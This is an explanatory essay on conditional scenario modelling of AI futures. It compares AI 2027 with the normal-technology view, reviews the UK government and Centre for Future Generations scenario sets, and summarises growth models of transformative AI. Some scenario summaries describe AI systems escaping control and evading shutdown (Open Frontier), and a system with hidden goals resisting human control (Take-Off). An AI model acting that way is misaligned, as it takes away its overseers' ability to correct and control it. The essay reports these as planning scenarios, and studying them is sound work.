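# Conditional scenario modelling: choosing a model for each combination of assumptions about the future of AI

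## What is conditional scenario modelling, and how does it differ from a single forecast?

Conditional scenario modelling is a way to forecast when the underlying assumptions are in dispute. The forecaster lists the combinations of assumptions that could turn out true, names the model that would apply under each, and marks the combinations for which nobody has a usable model. Someone making a single forecast instead picks the likeliest assumptions and works out what follows from them. Oil planners, economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used parts of conditional scenario modelling since about 1970, usually under other names.

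A dispute about AI that began in April 2025 shows the problem that conditional scenario modelling addresses. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland described in detail a near future in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. The same month, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without a sudden break in history.

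Seven months later, members of both groups compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near term without finding one. All of them thought it possible that AI would outscore the best humans on the standard tests of the day by 2027 or 2028. None would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Yet three of the AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence, by which they meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper), while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to go on outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 authors had moved their dates back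 by two to four years since April, and Kokotajlo (2026) published another update the following spring, but revisions of a few years still leave the two groups decades apart.

The two groups had much the same evidence but assumed different models. AI 2027 assumes that AI systems that do research produce better AI systems, which do research faster still. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that strong AGI would need feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace of progress however clever the systems in the laboratory become. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) states that its model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI automates the work of improving AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for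 the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### The terms

A model here means a stated set of quantities and relations between them from which one can derive a forecast, not a trained AI system. It need not consist of equations. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes the normal-technology view as a sort of causal model in which AI capabilities lead to products, then to users, and then to changes in organisations and law, with a limit on how fast each step can happen.

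A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, in words or numbers, with or without a probability. A case is one combination of answers to the uncertain assumptions, such as "progress continues and adoption is slow". Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, uses "scenario" for the combination itself, but separate terms are useful because a single case can have many scenarios. A table of cases lists all the cases under consideration and the model that applies in each. A gap is a case for which nobody has built an adequate model.

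A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome assuming that a stated condition holds. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. Suppose two forecasters agree that radical economic change by 2040 is 90 per cent likely if strong AGI arrives by 2035, and 5 per cent likely if it doesn't. One thinks strong AGI by 2035 is 60 per cent likely, and the other thinks it is 5 per cent likely. Their overall forecasts of radical change are therefore 56 and 9 per cent. Their crux is whether strong AGI arrives by 2035, so arguing about 2040 would not help them resolve their disagreement.

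The real dispute is somewhat like this. According to Asterisk, *AI 2027* accepts that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives and comes into use within the decade, their own view will have failed or lost its usefulness. But it can be hard to tell exactly where a model stops applying. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that their account would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending it as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and he gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. The later statement is easier to place in a table because it names the condition under which a reader should set the model aside.

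### Doubt about numbers and doubt about form

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, meaning which quantities belong in the model and how they are related. For example, Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, reproduces a range for future world oil demand that a large and well-respected oil company drew up in 1978. By 1984, actual demand was far outside that range.

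A toy version with round numbers shows how a careful range can miss so badly. Let demand start at 60 million barrels a day and grow at a steady yearly rate $g$, so that after $t$ years it is

$$D_t = D_0(1+g)^t.$$

A planner who is unsure whether $g$ is 2 or 4 per cent gets a range of 68 to 76 million barrels after six years. That range expresses parameter uncertainty. Now suppose that buyers respond to price, so that the right form is

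$$D_t = D_0(1+g)^t\left(\frac{P_t}{P_0}\right)^{-e},$$

where $P$ is the price and $e$ measures how strongly buyers cut back. If growth would otherwise have been 3 per cent, the price doubles and $e$ is 0.3, demand after six years is about 58 million barrels. The planner could have studied growth rates for a year, narrowed the range to a sliver, and been further from the truth in a more confident voice.

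Once somebody has thought of the missing term, modellers often treat doubt about the formula's form as doubt about a number, since setting $e$ to zero in the second formula gives the first. Before then, the planner has in effect set $e$ to zero with complete certainty and without noticing. *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this mistake. Many statistical models assume that a series keeps the same character over time, so that statistics from one 50-year stretch of a 200-year record would match those from another. When the world changes, they do not match, and the forecast depends on which stretch the modeller uses.

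### A table with an empty cell

A small table of cases for AI needs an outcome to forecast and at least two uncertain assumptions. For example, the outcome could be how much AI will have changed work and institutions in ten years, and the assumptions could be whether AI progress continues and whether the economy adopts AI quickly.

| | The economy adopts AI quickly | The economy adopts AI slowly |
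|---|---|---|
| AI progress continues | A feedback model: AI adds to research and production, which yield more and better AI | A diffusion model, with rates of adoption from electricity and other earlier technologies |
| AI progress stalls | No adequate model | A trend model, which carries recent productivity growth forward |

Both sides of the 2025 dispute belong in the top row. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they insist that they do not expect capabilities to hit a wall. So neither a disappointing new AI system nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view, which many of their readers had missed. Evidence about the columns would bear on it. On that, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replying on behalf of AI 2027, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative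 users of AI, while the most aggressive ones will set the speed. The two sides also disagree about whether automated research can accelerate itself, a question that would have its own dimension in a fuller table.

In the bottom right cell, AI stays about as capable as it is now and firms adopt it gradually. An economist can then project growth by extending the recent trend and adding a modest amount.

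The empty cell is the case in which progress stalls but today's AI spreads everywhere within a few years. The feedback model does not fit because capabilities no longer improve, and the diffusion model does not fit because its adoption rates come from technologies that took decades to spread. Whether a cell is a gap depends on what one wants to forecast. An economist could still add up the hours of work that present systems would save, which might be enough for someone who cares only about output. That total would not show how schools, courts or friendships adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor call the social effects of AI three to five years out "anyone's guess", even assuming that only current capabilities spread, and note that AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise.

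Kapoor and colleagues also draw a two-by-two chart with a thinly populated corner, but theirs sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to it. A shortage of researchers in one corner of that chart is different from a gap in a table of cases, where a model is missing, though the shortage may well cause the gap.

A table with two assumptions and two possible answers to each has four cells. The number of cells grows quickly as assumptions are added, so forecasters need ways to reduce it, such as morphological analysis, which lists every combination and removes the inconsistent ones.

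Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to mixing assumptions. They regard their view and that of AI 2027 as two coherent but very different causal accounts, and warn that combining pieces of both risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. A table of cases avoids this problem if the forecaster gives each cell a whole model with its own logic instead of filling it by averaging two neighbours.

### Stories, distributions and labelled grids

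The most familiar alternative to conditional scenario modelling is a single detailed story. Its writer has to say what happens next, and readers can check it. But a story covers only one path through one case, and readers easily take it for its author's forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to explain that AI 2027 depicts roughly their mode, the most likely course of events, while the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

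The spread in one model's probability distribution, such as the oil planner's range of 68 to 76, comes from uncertainty about the model's parameters. It makes the forecast look more cautious than a single number, but it leaves out the chance that the model has the wrong form. Each cell in a table of cases may well contain such a distribution.

A set of scenarios can also lack models. Convergence Analysis gives an example of a grid that crosses three timelines for AGI (business as usual, about 20 years, about 5 years) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, giving nine cells labelled "Scenario 1" to "Scenario 9". The grid is useful because it shows that someone who generally prefers AGI to arrive slowly might prefer it to arrive fast if safety turns out to be easy. But the cells contain only labels, and readers would need a model in each one to derive what would happen to, say,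 wages or the risk of a catastrophe.

### Where the parts come from

Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had the same difficulty. Wack, who headed the business environment division of the group's planning department from 1971 to 1981, describes an earlier trial at the French subsidiary, where he then worked. The planners made four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market. These scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. A later set of four covered the whole group, with different assumptions about growth, taxes and rival fuels. The numbers were reasonable, but top managers were still just as unable to act.

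It helped to look more closely at the people who drove the system. For Iran, the planners compared likely production with likely discoveries of new oil. In each scenario the country's reserves would last fewer and fewer years, so they concluded that Iran would stop expanding output and try to raise prices instead. This reasoning is a simple model in the sense defined above, and it gave the same answer in every scenario. Harvard Business Review's introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. The account comes from the man who ran the exercise, and it does not compare Shell with a company that planned differently.

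According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell never meant its scenarios chiefly as predictions, and Shell says the same of its 2026 set. Two of the set's three scenarios explore what could plausibly happen. The third assumes that society tries to limit warming to 1.5 degrees and describes how it might succeed.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) applies an economic model to a future in which designing human-level AI from scratch proves very hard, and people first learn to copy a human brain into a computer, cell by cell, without understanding how it works as a whole. Hanson calls such a copy an upload. Human labour would still be productive, so standard economics would still apply to it, except that a trained worker could now be duplicated. An upload who expects to earn more than the least it would accept to live on has reason to agree to be copied, and the copy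 can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Copying continues until wages fall to near the lowest that any such worker will accept, although total wealth rises.

Hanson also says that if the condition failed and people had loyal human-level AI to work for them, they would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure, and the analysis of wages would no longer be relevant. The essay covers one case in depth and describes a second only briefly. It gives no probability for the condition beyond calling the scenario "rather likely".

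Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced probabilities with The Uncertain Future, a web application they presented at a philosophy conference in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* asks users four linked questions: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how that would change if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupted research, and how it would change if methods of enhancing the human brain sped research up. Users draw a probability distribution for each component, such as how long computing power will keep growing at its usual rate, and the software combines them into a distribution over dates.

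Many users found that they had given less than half of their probability to the future they had thought of as the main one. For example, a story that depends on five independent developments, each 80 per cent likely, has a 33 per cent chance of coming true. Users who disagreed could also trace the disagreement to a particular component, its crux. But Rayhawk and colleagues fixed the model's structure in advance. The model was a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which. Users could change the numbers but not the arrows, so the application handled only parameter uncertainty.

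### Two claims on its behalf

Advocates of working through many cases hope first that it will expose gaps. Rayhawk and colleagues complained that the best-known futurists each concentrate on one scenario, and that policymakers therefore neglect the broad class of "everything else". An empty cell in a table is harder to overlook than a possibility nobody wrote down. But a table has cells only for assumptions that somebody thought to question, so the oil planner who never considered price would have left it out.

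The other claim is that the practice reduces overconfidence. Rayhawk and colleagues base this on psychological research by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from which they conclude that even experts place too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. If so, a single vivid story is a poor guide, but experiments would still have to test whether using several stories or models makes a forecaster better calibrated. Filling in a table of scenarios might just as easily convince a forecaster that it covers every possibility.

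## How are the assumptions chosen and the combinations cut to a workable number?

The two-axis method is the quickest way to build a table of cases. Planners list the factors that might shape the outcome, pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain, give each two opposite values, and write a story for each of the four combinations. The table of AI progress and adoption in the last section has this form, as did Wack's French trial. Workshops often use this method, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) note in *Polyscene*, and usually end with three to five stories.

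Four stories are easy to remember, but each still needs a value for every factor that is not on an axis, and the writer tends to pick whatever seems natural. For example, in a table of progress against adoption, the writer has to assume in each story either that anyone can download the best AI systems or that they can't, and nobody examines the alternative. Planners who want to vary more than two assumptions usually turn to morphological analysis.

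### Which assumptions go in

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) looks for factors that are both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. For its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), drawn up in 2023, it used desk research and expert workshops to identify 27 such factors, from limits on computing power to public sentiment. It then sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

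The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 factors and kept nine. It asked which would change a large decision, such as where to invest billions, and then set aside those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. It excluded a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as a cause, and job losses and the speed of adoption as consequences.

The Centre treats adoption as a consequence of other variables, reasoning that the number of users depends heavily on how capable AI is, who develops it and how hard they compete. That puts it closer to AI 2027 than to the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption has its own speed limits, and a planner who agreed with them would have made it a separate variable. It is hard to choose independent variables without already having a causal model in mind.

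In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues start instead from the people who will use the scenarios. They look for a company's "ghost scenario", the future that its present plans take for granted. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers revealed 15 assumptions behind the ghost scenario, which the management team narrowed to three or four. Unum, an insurer in the UK, chose two: whether AI would mainly displace workers or create skilled jobs, and how much the government would intervene. This produced four scenarios, including the ghost. Two of the four authors work for these companies, and the article does not compare the results with those of any other method.

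### Checking values in pairs

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised morphological analysis in the 1940s, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it to policy questions. The analyst chooses the variables, gives each a few possible values, and lists every combination that takes one value from each variable. In a step Ritchey calls cross-consistency assessment, the analyst then takes the values two at a time, asks whether both could hold in the same future, and deletes every combination that contains an impossible pair.

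If an analyst adds a third assumption to progress and adoption, whether AI displaces many workers or few, there are eight combinations and twelve pairs of values. Deciding that AI cannot displace many workers while firms adopt it slowly removes two combinations, one with continuing progress and one without, and leaves six. GO-Science's second set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), makes roughly this judgement but adds that even uneven adoption could displace a significant number of people, so the exclusion is less firm than "cannot" suggests.

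If variable $i$ has $v_i$ values, the number of combinations $N$ and the number of pairs $P$ are

$$N=\prod_i v_i, \qquad P=\sum_{i<j} v_i v_j.$$

For $n$ variables with two values each, these come to $2^n$ and $2n(n-1)$.

| Variables | Combinations | Pairs of values | Triplets of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, with two values each | 32 | 40 | 80 |
| 6, with two values each | 64 | 60 | 160 |
| 9, with two values each | 512 | 144 | 672 |
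| 6, with five values each | 15,625 | 375 | 2,500 |
| 14, with three or four values each | 15,116,544 | 981 | 12,856 |

With five two-valued variables, checking pairs of values saves no questions, because there are more pairs than combinations, but each question is easier to answer than one about a whole world. With six variables there are slightly fewer pairs than combinations, and the saving grows very quickly as more are added. Checking triplets saves less, and with nine two-valued variables it would be quicker to read all 512 combinations than to check every triplet.

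### The British government's scenarios

In 2023 GO-Science gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome is AI that only responds to requests and is overseen by a person, and the high outcome is an early AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. The office tested every outcome against every other and cut the 32 combinations to 13. If it removed combinations only by ruling out pairs of outcomes, it must have ruled out at least three of the 40 possible pairs, because each pair appears in only eight combinations.

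Experts then voted on the 13 to help the office find five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed to the project. They worked fast because the results had to feed into the AI Safety Summit that November, and GO-Science warns that it may have missed some evidence and perspectives.

In one of the five scenarios, AI disappoints investors. In another, technology firms sell narrow systems that start to replace workers. A third has a "Wild West" of moderately capable systems and more tools made for malicious use. The other two have very advanced AI. In one of these, unpredictable open source models cause serious harm. In the other, a single system may have become too general for anyone to test in all its uses.

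For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science made worker displacement a sixth uncertainty. Two extremes for each would give 64 combinations, but GO-Science reports no new count or vote. It describes the method as unchanged and presents five narratives, grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It scores each narrative from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, relative to what it considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

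| Narrative | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(In an annex, the office puts Slow Burn's access score at 2.)

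In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better designs. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at strategy and negotiation. A fall in AI share prices slows economic growth for a while. Many voters oppose the technology, and job losses remain mostly among junior staff.

Open Frontier has the same level of capability, but here the reason is that geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Businesses and criminals can therefore adapt AI cheaply, and criminals use it to run automated cyberattacks that last for weeks. AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control and evade shutdown.

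In both middle narratives, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more rather than to employ fewer people, real wages rise, and unemployment stays stable. Dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply nearly everyone, and firms replace their staff. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

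Take-Off begins in 2029, when automated research sets off rapid self-improvement. A partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the best systems, with China close behind. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training and resists human control. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race, and put it in charge of critical systems.

No narrative combines high capability with low adoption, which is close to the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect. GO-Science generally assumes that people will use better AI more because it will be more reliable and they will trust it, but accepts that law, culture and restricted access could hold adoption back. In Slow Burn, AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, but AI progress has slowed too. A department that tested its plans against all five narratives would therefore not test them against a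 future in which AI advances quickly but is not widely adopted. Open Frontier comes fairly close to the empty cell in the last section's table, where progress stalls and AI spreads quickly.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations turned each of its nine factors into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Others are whether one developer leads all its rivals by a year or more, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. Nine questions have 512 combinations of answers. The staff discarded some by looking at pairs and triplets of answers, then gathered the rest into about ten groups, merging any whose differences would not matter to a policymaker.

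The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its results using two main variables: whether AI automates AI research or progress stays gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. It has five scenarios, each with two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs short of good data and settles into narrow uses | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
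| Big AI | A few American firms dominate the market for AI agents | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Safety incidents bring governments together | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete through state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI research becomes fully automated | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

A single event often decides the ending. In Plateau, the leading company gambles in 2027 on training a model with five times more computing power than any public one. If the gamble fails, funding collapses, but cheap and useful AI remains. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases an open-weight model of similar strength, a research collective removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

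Twenty outside experts, none of whom worked directly in the industry, gave feedback on drafts. Their comments sometimes changed the selection. For example, the Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some advisers thought a long standoff was just as credible, so the scenario now includes both endings.

### A survey in place of a workshop

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept far more variables and surveyed more people about them. Their framework has 14 dimensions, such as who develops advanced AI and how quickly it arrives. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The 46 conditions give more than 15 million combinations. They recruited respondents from universities, AI companies, risk analysis, and forums and conferences on AI safety. Seventy-nine people rated how likely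 each condition was, and 42 rated how much it would affect security and stability.

On a scale of 0 to 100, respondents gave the highest impact scores to a fast takeoff (88), an arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). In a fast takeoff, AI goes quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. Respondents thought it most likely that advanced AI would come from the US or Europe (78). Its arrival in 20 to 40 years scored 66, in more than 40 years 43, and in less than 20 years 42. These opinions date from 2022. The scores are not probabilities, because the three answers about timing are mutually exclusive but their scores add up to 151.

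To build scenarios from single conditions, the researchers averaged the scores of each pair and used an algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar values. In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and advanced AI is more than 40 years away. Accelerating Change has powerful corporate monopolies and technology that advances faster than institutions. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general ability emerges from many modest systems working together. Emergence, which scored as the least likely and the most consequential, is a fast takeoff outside the West within 20 years.

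Averaging is a poor way to combine likelihoods. AGI scored 51 and a competitive takeoff 55, so the pair received 53, but the chance of two events both happening cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one. If the scores were probabilities and the events were independent, the chance of both would be 28 per cent. The algorithm also grouped conditions because they had similar scores, but such conditions may not be able to occur together. Kilian and colleagues note that Accelerating Change has some less intuitive features, such as good safety standards in a hostile world, and they consider this a strength because other scenarios seldom include such combinations. The survey is most useful as a record of what its respondents thought about each condition separately.

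### What the cutting leaves out

A planner who removes a combination as implausible is forecasting that it will not happen. The Centre for Future Generations removed every future with an escalating US–China AI race but no AI able to speed up research threefold, because it thought governments would not care enough without such gains. GO-Science kept a similar combination in its Open Frontier scenario, where AI helps with AI research without automating it, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and state cyberattacks are driving escalation. Either at least one of the two organisations misjudged which conditions can coexist, or they mean different things by rivalry.

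Discarding many unlikely combinations can also exclude a large total probability. If each of the 19 combinations that GO-Science discarded in 2023 had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, there would be a 19 per cent chance that one of them occurred. Users of the scenarios then make further cuts. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed advanced AI and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

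The Centre acknowledges that people differ about what is plausible, and it relied on internal argument and its outside experts to catch mistakes. That probably helps, but the experts were commenting on drafts, and it is easier to find fault with a scenario in a draft than to notice that one was removed earlier.

Some conflicts involve three values at once, and checking pairs cannot find them, so the Centre also checked triplets. In its example, one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no multilateral agreement. Any two of these can hold together. The first two can if there is an agreement, for instance, because the developer in front could then be an international consortium. The Centre concluded that all three cannot hold together and removed the combination. This excluded a future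 in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead. All three can hold in that case, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead.

Likelihood was not the main test for what remained. GO-Science's voters were choosing a varied set. The office declines to say how likely any scenario is, and it deliberately left out largely benign futures. None of the 2023 scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation. The Centre dropped the case in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Both choices are defensible, because readers want to find out where a policy fails, and policies seldom fail in a benign future. But anyone who reads the sets as a survey of what might happen will get too gloomy a picture.

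Using only the ends of each axis causes a different problem, because two outcomes that conflict at their extremes may be compatible at middle values. For example, fairly safe AI could coexist with some rivalry, even though perfectly safe AI amid reckless rivalry is hard to imagine. GO-Science called its two-valued axes "unrealistically binary" but defended them as a way to reach a manageable set before putting the detail back. Its final scores do include middle values, but it added them after choosing which combinations to keep.

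Abdelwahed and colleagues complain that morphological analysis gives an end state without the events that lead to it. Their program starts from a real situation and a list of possible events, each with its own conditions, and searches for the outcomes that a limited number of events can reach. Six countries form 15 pairs, each at war or at peace, which makes 32,768 combinations. Starting from January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight narratives. Asking whether a future can be reached evidently rules out far more combinations than asking whether its parts are compatible. Across the eight narratives, five pairs of countries go to war, including all three that actually did so by January 2026. The result is less convincing as a test of foresight, because the researchers published the rules after the wars had broken out. The Centre for Future Generations addresses the same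 complaint by hand, writing its scenarios year by year so that readers can see where two futures diverge.

### Stories without models

These exercises produce tables of cases in which most cells hold a story and few hold a model. The Centre for Future Generations comes nearest to supplying one. For each scenario it projects the computing power $C$ used in the largest training run of the year, starting from $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2024. Its rule amounts to

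$$C_{t+1} = g\,r^{t}\,C_t,$$

where $t$ counts the years from 2024, $g$ is the initial growth factor and $r$ is the rate at which that factor shrinks. In Plateau, $g$ is 2.5 and $r$ is 0.7, so by the fourth year the largest run is smaller than the one before. In Take-off, with 3.5 and 0.9, it is still more than doubling.

The Centre chose these rates to match the stories, and it adjusts the results where the plot requires. In Hot War, for example, it lowers growth to account for an invasion of Taiwan. The formula makes the scenarios easier to compare, but it cannot show that a story is wrong, because the stories came before the rates.

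GO-Science describes its economic assumptions in words, though for Augmented Growth it adds that the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. Transformation Economy and Take-Off show why verbal descriptions are not enough. In both, AI replaces workers on a large scale, only half of them find new jobs, and the gains go mainly to people who own assets. In Transformation Economy, the unemployed spend less and profits flow abroad, which cancels almost all the growth from AI. In Take-Off, the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom because the rich keep spending and investment surges.

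The economy could slump or boom, depending on how much more productive AI makes it, how much of their income the owners spend or invest at home, and how much profit leaves the country. A model would relate these quantities and show roughly where a slump turns into a boom. GO-Science reports that more detailed analysis is under way in the government's Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming AI Economics Institute.

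## Which model of economic growth applies under which assumptions about AI?

The British government's scenarios leave open whether mass displacement of workers by AI would end in a slump or a boom. Growth economists have several sets of equations for much of this question, because the right set depends on what AI turns out to be able to do.

For well over a century, output per person in rich countries has grown at a roughly constant rate, and workers have received a roughly constant share of income. The economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out both regularities in 1957. AI could end either of them, and Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of how this could happen in their paper *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in September 2025 and published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. The models' results depend mainly on two assumptions: how easily machines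 can replace people in producing goods and services, and whether machines can also replace people in research.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how far producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10 per cent dearer relative to another, producers cut its relative use by about 5 per cent. Economists often assume that $\sigma$ is the same at every scale, which gives the constant-elasticity production function. With two groups of tasks it is

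$$Y=\left[(1-s)\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+s\,Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $Y$ is total output, $X$ and $Z$ are the amounts of work done in the two groups, and $s$ is the second group's share of spending when both amounts are 1. Suppose that each group starts with half of spending, and AI then multiplies $Z$ while $X$ stays at 1.

| Work done in the second group ($Z$) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
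|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Economists call the inputs complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. With complements, the exponent on $Z$ is negative, so the second term shrinks towards zero as $Z$ grows, and output approaches a ceiling of

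$$Y_{\max}=(1-s)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $s$ both at 0.5, the ceiling is 2. The tasks AI doesn't take over limit output, just as a builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers. If $\sigma$ stays at 0.5, the ceiling is 10 when the tasks AI takes over account for 90 per cent of spending and 100 when they account for 99 per cent, so automating the last few tasks raises the ceiling more than automating all the others.

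Two forecasters could therefore agree that AI will become a thousand times more productive at half of all work, yet one could expect output to double and the other could expect it to rise more than 250-fold. They disagree only about the value of $\sigma$. But the ceiling on output disappears when $\sigma$ rises past 1, so in practice this works like a change in the form of the model.

### Matching the models to the assumptions

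Most estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1 today. Machines accumulate and people do not, so growth has depended on technology that lets each worker do more. Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative if it makes machines close enough substitutes for people to drive growth on their own. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, output is

$$Y=AK+BL,$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines, $L$ is labour, and $A$ and $B$ are their productivities. Machines can now build more machines without more workers. If people reinvest a fifth of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, then once machines do nearly all the work, output grows at about $0.2A-0.05$ a year. That is 5 per cent if $A$ is 0.5 and 15 per cent if $A$ is 1. If technology keeps raising $A$, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

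The table below summarizes Trammell and Korinek's results for the long run. The first row describes the economy as it has been. "Accelerating" means the growth rate grows exponentially. "Explosive" means output would become infinite at a finite date, which is a sign that the model stops applying before then.

| Assumption about AI | Model | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines complement people, who also do the research | Standard growth model, σ at or below 1 | Steady | Steady | Rise with output |
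| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes in production | Capital and labour, σ above 1 | Accelerating | Falls towards zero | Accelerate |
| Machines are perfect substitutes in production | Capital and labour simply add up | Accelerating | Falls towards zero | Stagnate |
| Machines can build machines, but consumer goods still need people | Separate equations for the two sectors, σ = 1 for consumer goods | Accelerating | Can stay steady | Accelerate |
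| Imperfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Adds land as a third input with a fixed share of income | Faster but steady | Falls towards zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | The same | Faster but steady | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |
| AI automates research only, and new ideas get harder to find quickly | Research model with weak feedback | Faster but steady | Probably stays above zero | Depend mainly on production |
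| AI automates research only, and new ideas get harder to find only slowly | Research model with strong feedback | Explosive | Probably stays above zero | Depend mainly on production |
| AI automates research only, but experiments have to happen one after another | Research model with a speed limit | Faster but steady | Probably stays above zero | Depend mainly on production |
| AI automates research only, and rivals quickly overtake each inventor | Model of competition between innovators | May rise or fall | Probably stays above zero | Depend mainly on production |
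| AI automates both production and research | The two combined | Explosive in most versions | Depends mainly on production | Depend mainly on production |

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output rose a hundredfold while labour's share dropped from 60 to 3 per cent, total wages would be five times as high. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once the stock of equipment has caught up. If their skills differ, existing workers gain overall from trading with them, although those in the most exposed jobs may lose.

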